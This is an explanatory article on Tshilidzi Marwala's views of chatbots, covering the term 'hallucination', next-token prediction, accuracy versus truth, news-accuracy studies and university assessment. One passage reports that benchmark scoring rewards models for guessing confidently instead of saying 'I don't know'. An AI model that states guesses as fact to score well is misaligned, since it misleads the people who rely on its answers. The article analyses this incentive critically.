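# Tshilidzi Marwala on generative AI, ChatGPT and large language models

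## Who is Tshilidzi Marwala, and how does he explain ChatGPT's errors?

Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African engineer and artificial intelligence researcher. Since March 2023 he has been a UN Under-Secretary-General and Rector of the United Nations University, a think tank and teaching institution based in Tokyo. He writes and lectures for general audiences about generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, code or other content on request. The best known is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Marwala thinks such tools are useful, but he warns that they produce plausible text, which is often false.

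Marwala grew up in Duthuni, a village in the Venda region in far northern South Africa, studied mechanical engineering in Cleveland, Ohio, and completed a doctorate at Cambridge in 2000. He told the United Nations podcast *Awake at Night* that he came to AI by accident, after a fellow student described the subject over lunch. His thesis used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights, to find faults in structures from their vibrations. The network classified a structure as healthy or faulty and then identified the type of fault. He likens this to how his grandmother tested her clay pots, by knocking on each one and keeping those that rang for a long time. As vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg from 2018 to February 2023, he introduced a compulsory AI course. He joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023.

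Marwala's own writing on ChatGPT from 2023 is hard to find. The University of Johannesburg carried several opinion pieces about AI that February, his last month in charge, and a reader could easily credit him with them, but other people wrote them. Van Eck (2023), in *CHATGPT signals the end of education as we know it*, writes as head of the university's private law department. Mpedi (2023), in *AI is rolling out at science fiction speed*, was about to succeed Marwala as vice-chancellor. A third piece came from Sinha, Burd and du Preez (2023), in *How ChatGPT Could Revolutionize Academia*. Even Games (2023), in *AI and the future of Africa*, an interview with Marwala that opens with ChatGPT, quotes nothing from him about it. For that year the record consists mostly of other people's summaries. His main statements since then are these:

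- 11 May 2023: in an interview, CNBC Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he was optimistic about ChatGPT in education. The written summary is machine-generated and carries a warning that it may be inaccurate.
- 26 October 2023: in a lecture he divided AI into prediction, clustering and generative machines and put ChatGPT among the generative ones, according to Tammik (2023), in *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*.
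- 17 July and 26 September 2024: in two articles for the South African news site Daily Maverick, on AI in general, he argued that accuracy is not truth and that AI is not a high-precision technology.
- 25 August 2025: he attacked the word "hallucination" in the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*.
- 13 October 2025: he contrasted chatbots with search engines in a Daily Maverick article, which reappeared a day later as the United Nations University's *Is Generative AI a New Frontier in Digital Interaction*.
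- 14 July 2026: Whitehead (2026), in *'Accuracy Is Not Truth'*, reported his warning to a University of Johannesburg conference against relying on probabilistic AI.
- 28 July 2026: "I would not trust AI", he said in the podcast episode, the United Nations' *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, and told listeners to use it, doubt it and verify it.

### Predicting the next word

Marwala's explanation of chatbot errors starts with how developers train a large language model, the system at the core of ChatGPT. They have the model predict each successive token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Suppose, for simplicity, that a training text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the model has only three candidates for the next token. The probabilities in this example are invented.

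| Candidate | Probability the model gives it | Penalty if the text continues with it |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. If the text continues with "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the model had given Canberra a probability of 0.95, the penalty would have been only about 0.05. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces this penalty, and moves on to more text.

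"Right" here means only that the writer of the text used that word. If a careless writer had put "Sydney", the same procedure would have pushed the model towards "Sydney". The penalty therefore measures how well the model's predictions match the text, and it reflects their accuracy only to the extent that the writers were accurate.

When a user asks a question, the software typically draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With the numbers above, it would draw "Sydney" about three times in ten. The next words would then follow from "Sydney", perhaps with a remark about the harbour, and the sentence would read as smoothly as a correct one.

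### The case against "hallucination"

"Hallucination" is the common name for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In the United Nations University article, Marwala calls the word a lazy and misleading metaphor. A person who hallucinates has a vivid sensory experience of something that isn't there. A language model perceives nothing, so in his view the comparison fails. He calls a model's false statement "a prediction error rooted in its core design".

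He ties the error to maximum likelihood, the statistical principle of choosing whatever makes the observed data most probable. A prompt can have several coherent continuations, and the model cannot always separate the correct one from a plausible fabrication. True but rare facts lie at the tail of the probability distribution, where the model can treat them as statistical noise. The model also lacks "an inherent mechanism for saying 'I don't know'", so when it has no fact, it produces something that sounds like one. He therefore wants models to signal how certain their answers are.

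Marwala repeats the point about rare facts in his interviews. He told the United Nations podcast that a question about Adam Smith brings up the economist because that Adam Smith has a huge Wikipedia page, and that AI works well for mainstream things. He told UN Today that he is still waiting for a large language model that works in Venda, his mother tongue.

Marwala has three objections to the word. He thinks it mystifies the problem by making an error sound like a glitch in an emerging consciousness, when the causes are ordinary, such as incomplete or biased training data and missing fact checks. He thinks it misleads the public into picturing a flawed human-like mind, which encourages both hype and fear. And he thinks it helps companies avoid responsibility, because people come to blame the machine instead of its developer. He would rather say "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation"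 or "factual inconsistency".

The complaint about blame is the most persuasive of these, since a company does gain if customers regard a product defect as a charming quirk. The claim about the public may well be right too, but Marwala cites no survey or experiment for it. His replacement terms also have more problems than he suggests. Neurologists and psychologists use "confabulation" for patients, often with memory damage, who fill gaps with false memories that they sincerely believe. The word suits a chatbot better than "hallucination" does, because it describes filling gaps rather than seeing things, but it still comes from the study of human minds. "Fabrication" ordinarily suggests an intention to deceive.

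He has not kept to his own rule either. Seven weeks later, in the October United Nations University article, he described a chatbot's mistakes about which famous South Africans are Venda. He called one mistake a "pure 'hallucination'" and asked who is responsible "when an AI hallucinates". The word is probably too well established for even its critics to avoid.

### Testing the technical claims

Marwala writes that language models in essence identify an incredibly complex "hidden Markov model" for language. This is at best an analogy. A hidden Markov model is an older statistical tool in which a system moves through a series of unseen states. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces a visible symbol, such as a word. All information about the past has to pass through the current state, so a model with 1,024 states can carry at most ten bits of it. ChatGPT and its main rivals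 grew out of a different design, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to calculate the next token directly from every earlier token in the model's window, which can hold many thousands. One could still call this process a Markov chain, since the next token depends only on the text in the window, but its state would be that visible text rather than something hidden.

The analogy fits Marwala's habit of describing new systems in terms of old ones. He said at Sophia University in October 2023 that most of the algorithms in use are decades old, according to Sophia Magazine's *Exploring the Future of AI*. On the United Nations podcast he said he sees few architectures today that he did not see in the 1980s. He is right about neural networks and the basic method of training them, but Google researchers introduced the transformer, the part that matters most for a chatbot, in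 2017.

Marwala's use of "maximum likelihood" conflates how a model is trained with how it generates text. The term is correct for training by prediction, because minimizing the sum of the penalties is the same as making the training text as probable as possible. But it doesn't follow that a chatbot always tries to write the most probable sequence of words, as he claims, because the software usually chooses tokens with some randomness.

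Maximum likelihood by itself penalises a model for treating rare facts as noise. Suppose a continuation occurs once in a hundred cases. A model that gives it a probability of 0.01 has an average penalty of about 0.056 over all the cases, while one that gives it 0.0001 has an average penalty of about 0.092. The penalty is logarithmic, so it rises steeply when a model gives a very low probability to something that does occur, and the average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Marwala was therefore right that poorly represented things are marginalised, but wrong to say on the podcast that the method does this "by design".

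He also appealed there to the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, as evidence that everyone who studies AI knows it to be inexact. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the theory in 1984. Its results give the number of examples a learner needs to keep its error below a chosen level, with a chosen degree of confidence. In the simplest case, the learner picks from a finite list of rules, one of which is correct. With 1,000 candidate rules, 231 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate no higher than 5%, and 1,152 examples lower that limit to 1%. The theory is not evidence that any particular AI system is inaccurate, though it does assume that new cases resemble the training examples, and the questions people ask a chatbot may not.

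A better account of rare facts appeared within two weeks of Marwala's article. In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) relate writing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that wrote only true statements could also do the judging, so whatever makes judging hard must also make writing hard. For example, no pattern lets a learner work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they argue, a model fresh from prediction training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This supports Marwala's claim that rare facts are a weak point. But the model makes these errors because it has too little evidence to tell the true date from the alternatives, even when the training text contains no errors. Cleaner data, which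 is high on his list of remedies, would therefore not remove the problem.

The same paper contradicts him on "I don't know", which a model can produce like any other sequence of tokens. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the phrase's rarity to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores tune it to guess. The paper's remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

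OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Chatbots also decline to answer for other reasons. In Daily Maverick's *Moving beyond misconceptions to embrace a new frontier in the evolution of generative AI* (2025), RJ van Spaandonk, a generative AI practitioner, describes trying to repeat Marwala's Venda questions. GPT-5 Pro refused to infer anyone's ethnic identity because it classed the matter as sensitive. This shows that a model can withhold an answer, but it isn't evidence that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. The SimpleQA figures are much more relevant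 to that question.

Marwala's criticism of the companies therefore holds up better than his technical explanation. Developers could say they can't prevent guessing if it were simply built into the design, but if it persists partly because of how people score models, people can change the scoring.

### Does prediction rule out understanding?

When someone gives a language model a prompt, Marwala writes, "it doesn't think or understand"; it simply predicts one plausible word after another. He treats the second claim as if it established the first, but it doesn't, because the training penalty determines which outputs count as good and leaves open how the network produces them. For example, the model gets a low penalty for completing "37 × 48 =" if it gives a high probability to 1,776. Memory is not enough for products that never occurred in its training text, so the model needs some procedure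 to work them out. After training models to predict text, developers also reward them for whole answers that succeed, such as a program that runs correctly. At that stage, the goal is no longer to match the next word someone wrote.

A result from the month before Marwala's article had already made the word "simply" hard to defend. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google's language model, scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each. Gemini solved five within the time limit, working in ordinary language, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions, as Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves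 gold-medal standard*.

The contest sets new problems, so the model could not copy their solutions from its training text. A system that could only imitate the sound of mathematics might write convincing prose, but graders looking for a complete proof would give it few points. So a model that began with next-token prediction can carry out long, correct and original reasoning. Marwala's description of a machine "extending a pattern without a grounding in factual reality" doesn't fit this case well.

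Whether Gemini understands the mathematics depends on what "understand" means. If it means applying concepts correctly to new problems and following out the consequences, the Olympiad result is strong evidence that Gemini does. But a proof can't settle the question if understanding requires conscious experience, or meanings learned through contact with the world. The philosopher John Searle made that point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a person who follows a good enough rulebook could return perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Marwala does not say which sense he intends. His remark that AI does not perceive reality suggests the second. But he also lists the lack of "true comprehension" among the causes of errors. That explanation needs the first sense, and the Olympiad result is evidence against a lack of understanding in that sense.

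His explanation of errors doesn't depend on the claim. Students who understand a subject well still guess in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. A model also can't work out a stranger's birthday that appeared once or never in its training text, however well it reasons.

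## Can a chatbot's answers be trusted as facts?

In a July 2024 essay, Marwala describes asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, who Tshianeo Marwala was. She was his grandmother, the potter who tested her pots by ear, and she died while he was a first-year student in Cleveland. Gemini described Marwala himself instead, saying that Tshianeo Marwala was a man and a former vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, known for his work on artificial intelligence.

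The United Nations University republished the essay as *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*. In it, Marwala uses "accuracy" to mean how closely a system's outputs match the data or outcomes people measure them against, and "truth" to mean whether a statement matches reality. He calls Gemini's answer highly accurate for Tshilidzi but untrue of Tshianeo, and attributes the confusion to his own much larger presence on the internet.

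Gemini's reply was neither accurate nor true as an answer to the question he asked, so it is an odd example of accuracy without truth. It is a better example of a common name displacing a rare one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens. When a model in effect has to choose between two people, the one who appears more often in its training text starts with a higher probability, which can outweigh evidence in the prompt such as the spelling of a first name.

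Marwala goes too far when he writes that "the laws of probability dictate" the confusion. Treating an unfamiliar name as a misspelling is often sensible, and his own essay once spells his grandmother's name "Tshianelo". But Gemini could have said it had no information about Tshianeo and asked whether he meant Tshilidzi.

Amazon's recruitment tool fits his argument better. The company trained it on CVs from past applicants, most of them men, and it marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Such a program can closely match a company's past decisions and still be wrong about who would do the job well. Marwala makes a similar point about software that rates employees by hours worked and emails sent, which would give a high score to someone close to burnout. His stock market example is weaker, because a price forecast upset by an unexpected political event is just inaccurate.

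### Can squared error measure truth?

Marwala blames the confusion on mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predictions and actual values. He argues that this measure suits continuous quantities such as temperature, but that truth is discrete, since he either was born in Duthuni or wasn't.

Squared error can score yes-or-no claims if the prediction is a probability. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A model that gives "Marwala was born in Duthuni" a probability of 0.8 is off by 0.2, so its penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. If it gives the same probability to "Marwala was born in London", the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts this way in 1950. The table compares his method with the logarithmic penalty.

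| Probability the model gives a statement | Squared penalty if true | Squared penalty if false | Logarithmic penalty if true | Logarithmic penalty if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Squared error also favours a model whose probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty. Suppose 80% of the statements of some kind are true. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The average is 0.20 for a model that always gives a probability of 1, and 0.25 for one that always gives 0.5. Using any single probability other than 0.8 results in an average penalty above 0.16.

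Marwala illustrates a continuous value with a doctor who is 81.3% accurate and so diagnoses 813 of every 1,000 patients correctly. Each of the 1,000 diagnoses is either right or wrong, and the percentage comes from counting the right ones.

Developers mainly train language models with the logarithmic penalty, which Kalai and colleagues treat as standard for training by prediction. So even if squared error had the flaw Marwala describes, that flaw would not explain why chatbots make things up.

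His broader point still holds, because both penalties compare a model with records of the world. A model can fit those records well and still be wrong about the world.

### Is very precise AI only memorising?

In September 2024, Marwala made a stronger claim in the United Nations University's *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology*. He wrote that AI that is too precise is flawed because it is "memorising instead of learning", which he calls overfitting. Overfitting is a real problem, but precision alone is not a sign of it.

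Suppose an engineer measures how far a beam bends under ten different loads. The true relationship is close to a straight line, and each measurement is slightly off. A straight line drawn through the results will miss most of the ten points by a little. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all of them, but it overfits by swinging up and down to follow the measurement errors, so its prediction for an eleventh load may be far off.

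Researchers check for overfitting by testing a model on cases that they kept out of its training. A program that classifies tumours has overfitted if it gets 100% of its training images right but only 70% of new ones. A program that gets 96% of its training images and 95% of new ones right shows little sign of overfitting, because the gap between the two scores is small. A score of 99% on the new images would not be suspicious either. High accuracy on new cases is good evidence that a model has learned something general, provided that the cases really are new. That is hard to guarantee with language models, because their training text covers so much of the web.

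Memorising isn't always a flaw. A model can't work out from general rules that Marwala was born in Duthuni, so it must either have memorised this or look it up.

Marwala also contrasts AI, which works with probabilities, with nuclear technology, which he calls highly deterministic. But nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and engineers can control a reactor because the average over an enormous number of these random events is very stable. A system that works with probabilities can therefore be precise, and only measurement can show how precise a given AI system is. Marwala's practical warning is sounder. He says that a tumour classifier can miss a tumour or report one that isn't there, and that employers who think AI is infallible may let it make decisions it shouldn't.

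### The Venda identity test

Marwala turned to chatbots and search engines in October 2025. In his United Nations University article he compares a search engine to a librarian, who directs readers to sources and leaves them to judge. Generative AI is a storyteller, which strings together plausible words. To show the difference, he asked "a well-known generative AI" to identify famous Venda people, a subject he knows well because he is Venda himself. It labelled him correctly, but he reports three errors:

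- It said that Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa, was not Venda but could speak the language. Ramaphosa is Venda. Marwala suspects that the chatbot mistook his birthplace, Soweto, for his heritage.
- It called the theologian Tinyiko Maluleke Venda. He is Tsonga, with strong ties to Valdezia, a historic Tsonga settlement near Venda territory.
- It called Frank Chikane, a church leader and anti-apartheid activist, Venda, which he is not. Marwala thinks it may have been misled by Chikane's activism at the University of the North, which is close to the Venda region.

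The explanations are guesses, since Marwala could not trace how the chatbot arrived at its answers. He concedes that many South Africans might also get Maluleke wrong.

Marwala lists four dangers of using generative AI as a search engine. A chatbot gives a finished answer without showing where it came from. Its fluent, confident prose makes falsehoods sound true. Its training text ends at a cut-off date, yet it will still try to answer questions about later events. And when it is wrong, it's unclear who is responsible. He still recommends generative AI for summarising, tutoring, coding and creative exploration.

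Marwala hopes that chatbots will handle factual questions through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first looks up documents and then writes an answer based on them. If a user asked about Ramaphosa's background, such a system might find a biography, add the relevant passages to the question, and have the model answer from them with a link. Marwala would like the documents to come from a verified database. He writes that users must be sceptical themselves "until such systems become commonplace".

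### Van Spaandonk's reply

Chatbots that search the web were already common when Marwala wrote that. RJ van Spaandonk, a generative AI practitioner, pointed out in a Daily Maverick reply to him that leading chatbots could search in real time, run code and connect to outside databases. A chatbot that searches can include links and recent news in its answers, so two of the four dangers were partly out of date.

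Van Spaandonk also found serious faults in the test. Marwala didn't give his prompt or name the model, and the free and paid versions of a single product can differ greatly. He didn't say how many names the chatbot produced either, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Three errors would be 30% of ten names but only 0.3% of a thousand, though a list of a thousand famous Venda people is hard to imagine. The test is therefore only anecdotal evidence, but it does include a mistake about the country's president.

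Van Spaandonk then tried the test himself, but changed too much for it to count as a replication. Marwala had asked for famous Venda people, whereas Van Spaandonk asked GPT-5 Pro how to determine a South African's "tribal identity" and, when it refused, gave it the three disputed names. His opening prompt also told the model that such identity doesn't depend on where someone was born or lives, which warned it against the kind of mistake Marwala suspected.

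The model was OpenAI's most advanced, which cost R4,000 a month for near-unlimited use. It had internet access, so it could have found Marwala's article, which contained the right answers. Van Spaandonk did not forbid it to look until a later prompt.

GPT-5 Pro suggested that Ramaphosa was Venda but would not confirm it. It labelled Maluleke Tsonga because he had identified himself that way, and refused to label Chikane. Van Spaandonk reports comparable results from Claude, Gemini and Grok. He admired GPT-5 Pro's caution, which is a reasonable way to treat people's ethnicity, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly. A proper replication would give Marwala's original request to several named models, free and paid, with search on and off, and count the right and wrong names.

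Van Spaandonk also attributes hallucinations largely to bad prompting. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### What happens when chatbots search?

Larger studies show that chatbots answer much more accurately when they can search the web. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues spent two weeks in February 2026 asking six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about that day's BBC News reports. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, while GPT-5 got 85%. When the researchers switched off web search for the questions from the US and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with the 20%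 expected from guessing.

So retrieval does much of what Marwala hoped it would. The scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because each question came with five possible answers. When the chatbots had to write their own answers to one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

Search also changes the typical error. In more than 70% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a source with different details. In the second case, the librarian has fetched the wrong book, in Marwala's terms, and the chatbot has invented nothing. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot took its answer from English-language reports, which gave 10–12%.

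Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, scoring 79% overall against 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, although the researchers sent all the questions from American servers, which may have favoured English sources. The researchers did not test Venda, which has far fewer speakers than Hindi. But search can't do much to help chatbots answer questions about the kind of local fact Marwala worries about if few web pages mention it.

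The chatbots had even more trouble with questions that contained a mistake. In one, the researchers credited a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the BBC had credited to the Center for Progressive Reform. Four chatbots that got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right got only 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) of these right. The sample was fairly small, at 100 English questions each.

The best-known study of chatbots and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

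The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presented 45% as the share of answers that misrepresent the news. That overstates the finding, because the figure includes poor sourcing and missing context. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. They were also judging products that compete with their employers for an audience. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. In July 2026, when the answers were a year old, the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

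Web search can bring in falsehoods too. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. In August 2024, the ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time and repeated a false claim 18% of the time, according to The Decoder. A year later, after web search had spread, they never declined and repeated false claims 35% of the time. Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise, because the share of answered questions with a false claim also went up, from about 26% to 35%.

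Chatbots did better in a newer test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engine, Marwala's librarian, is therefore not always the safer guide. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

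In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained almost exactly as much knowledge as those who used internet search. This counts against Marwala's warning that anyone who treats generative AI as a search engine risks "replacing knowledge with confusion".

Other results from 2026 are less reassuring. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions. Many were reliable, but some gave outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. The error rates in these studies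 vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Picking one fact from five options is easier than getting every statement right in a long answer about an election.

### Doubt and verify

Marwala's 2026 advice to doubt AI and verify, or "cross-validate", its answers only helps people who know that it can be wrong. When he said on the United Nations podcast that "we always know that AI is not accurate", the host, Melissa Fleming, objected that ordinary people think it is all-knowing. He replied by describing what students learn in AI courses, then recommended AI literacy, an understanding of how AI works and fails.

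In a BBC survey cited by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults and almost half of under-35s said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. People also tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error, according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

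Verifying an answer also takes more than checking that it has a link. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries, NPR reported. Asking a second chatbot is a weak form of cross-validation, since Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from all four companies they tested gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions. It is better to open the source and then look for another that doesn't depend on it.

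People also have to realise that an answer needs checking. The cheap AI test for breast cancer risk that Marwala described on the podcast could miss a cancer, though he said the worst it could do was send someone to a doctor unnecessarily. A woman with a reassuring result has little reason to ask for a second test, and a chatbot's wrong answer can also reassure people enough that they don't check it. Marwala spotted Gemini's mistake about his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala, at once because he knew her, but its account would have looked sensible to a stranger.

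## What does he think universities should teach and assess?

South African business schools tested ChatGPT on 15 MBA modules in 2023. It passed 12, taking an average of nine minutes per paper, according to BusinessLIVE's *AI passes South African MBA exams* (2023). Many South African universities had moved exams online during the Covid-19 lockdowns and had not gone back to supervised halls, so a student at home could use ChatGPT the same way.

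Universities first reacted by updating their plagiarism rules, as Malinga (2023) reported that June in *ChatGPT forces SA varsities to rethink plagiarism policies*. In March, McKenna, Dixon and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *ChatGPT is the push higher education needs to rethink assessment* that the tests themselves had to change. Marwala made his clearest statement of that view three years later. Until then he talked mostly about the curriculum and access.

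### The Johannesburg AI course

His most concrete proposal, a free online course called Artificial Intelligence in the 4IR (Fourth Industrial Revolution), is older than ChatGPT. He introduced it as vice-chancellor. It lasts two weeks, according to Games, and Marwala made it compulsory for all of the university's 50,000 or so students. He said in Times Higher Education's *Tshilidzi Marwala on tackling society's issues with AI* (2023) that the course only explains what AI can and can't do and some of its pitfalls, although people expect it to be full of algorithms.

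The syllabus in the University of Johannesburg's brochure *Artificial Intelligence in the 4IR* (2021) has eight units, which cover automation, the history of AI, the basics of machine learning, AI in business around the world, AI in China, the future of work, ethics, and speculation about superintelligence. None covers generative AI, which is unsurprising a year before ChatGPT. Students work at their own pace, answer multiple-choice questions and need 50% to pass, so a chatbot that could pass MBA papers could almost certainly pass the course for them.

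It's unclear when the course became compulsory. The University of Johannesburg's *UJ introduces two 100% free fully online course (MOOCS) to the public* says the course was introduced in 2019 and describes students as "encouraged" to complete it. Times Higher Education dates the compulsory version to 2021. But in December 2022 Marwala said that AI "is being made a compulsory course", according to Stuff's *Two universities make AI courses compulsory* (2022). The university probably offered the course first and required it later, perhaps only near the end of his term.

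None of these accounts includes a completion rate or a measure of what students learned. Kazakhstan, which has also made AI a mandatory part of higher education, reports that more than 673,000 students have earned certificates in basic AI literacy, according to IAUP's *Universities After AI* (2026). That figure measures only how many students finished.

### From Warwick to Geneva

Marwala gave two lectures on universities and AI in 2024. At the University of Warwick, he called for universities to teach AI and other new technologies across disciplines, with industry partnerships and hands-on work. He also wanted affordable devices, remote and blended courses, and AI tools suited to different languages, according to India Education Diary's *United Nations University Rector Professor Tshilidzi Marwala Delivers Annual Lecture*.

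In October he spoke to South African university leaders. According to *Tshilidzi Marwala’s vision for transformative Higher Education* (2024), a report by USAf, the universities' national association, he expected generative AI to tailor teaching material to a student's language and culture, free lecturers from routine administration and help students in remote areas study for degrees. He added that short courses and micro-credentials (certificates for particular skills) were complementing or even replacing traditional degrees.

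These proposals are directions more than plans, as neither account of the lectures includes a timetable, a budget or any form of examination. The lack of an examination matters most for micro-credentials, because an employer has little reason to value a certificate for one skill unless the test is sound.

In June 2025 Marwala told a conference in Istanbul that universities developed the methods behind OpenAI's systems but no longer have enough computing power to keep up, and that they must not be "cast aside". His remedy, reported in Times Higher Education's *Ensure universities not ‘cast aside’ in AI development, v-c urges* (2025), is closer collaboration with companies and more movement of staff and students between universities and companies. He praised Stanford, where it isn't always clear whether an expert belongs to the university or to Silicon Valley.

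Stanford is an awkward model for Johannesburg. Marwala conceded that this kind of closeness is only possible in countries with large computing facilities, and he complained in the same session that the United States and China account for over 80% of investment in AI. He didn't mention that academics who depend on a company for computing power or salaries may be less willing to criticise its products. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Manamela Tells Universities the AI Question Is Who Builds It* that South Africa's higher education minister, Buti Manamela, has since taken up the same theme.

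At that conference, Marwala said that technological literacy, and above all AI literacy, should be a core requirement for every student. He said existing AI teaching is usually either too technical or "not grounded in ethics". The Johannesburg course avoids both faults because it involves no coding and has a unit on ethics. Jun-ichi Takada, a speaker from the Institute of Science Tokyo, gave another reason for such teaching when he said that some students trust generative AI more than they trust their professors.

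Marwala turned to assessment in July 2026, in an interview during a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. He said that if AI can do the analytical work universities used to test, they have to rethink "what we're actually assessing and why". The quotation comes from the United Nations University's *You Can't Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It*. He doesn't name any form of examination in the published extract. The university's summary of the interview, under the same title, lists what he thinks universities should keep developing: critical thinking, judgment, curiosity, clear communication and the ability to evaluate AI-generated content.

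### What a take-home essay still shows

A test is evidence of a skill only if people who lack the skill tend to fail it. Suppose a lecturer sets a take-home essay on whether a higher minimum wage would raise youth unemployment in South Africa. In this invented example, 700 of 1,000 students can do the analysis and 300 can't. Without AI, 90% of the capable students and 20% of the others hand in a good essay. With a chatbot, 90% of both groups do. The lecturer could then question everyone who wrote a good essay, and 90% of the capable students and 20% of the others would pass.

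| Result | Students who can do the analysis | Students who can't | Share who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay, no chatbots | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| Good essay, chatbots available | 630 | 270 | 70% |
| Good essay with chatbots available, then a passed oral | 567 | 54 | 91% |

The 70% in the second row is the share of capable students in the class, so a good essay is no longer evidence that its author can do the analysis, which is Marwala's point. The lecturer can still check the sources and still learns that the student can submit a competent document on time, but a strong student cannot prove their analytical ability with the essay alone.

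The assumption about chatbots is plausible. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written by GPT-4 to unsupervised psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of these answers, and on average they gave GPT-4's work higher grades than real students' work.

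In an oral exam, the lecturer could ask why the student trusted one wage study over another, or whether the argument holds for domestic workers, whose employers are households. A student who had only read the chatbot's essay would struggle to answer. But in the example, 63 capable students fail, perhaps because they are nervous or are speaking a second language. Examining each of the 900 students for fifteen minutes would also take 225 hours.

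The lecturer could test a different skill by having students check a chatbot's essay that contains a wrong wage figure, a source that doesn't support the claim it's cited for, and a conclusion about cause based only on correlation. Students would have to find and correct the faults, then explain their corrections. This is close to the evaluation of AI-generated content that Marwala wants universities to teach. A student working at home could use a second chatbot to do the checking, so the exercise needs supervision or a conversation afterwards.

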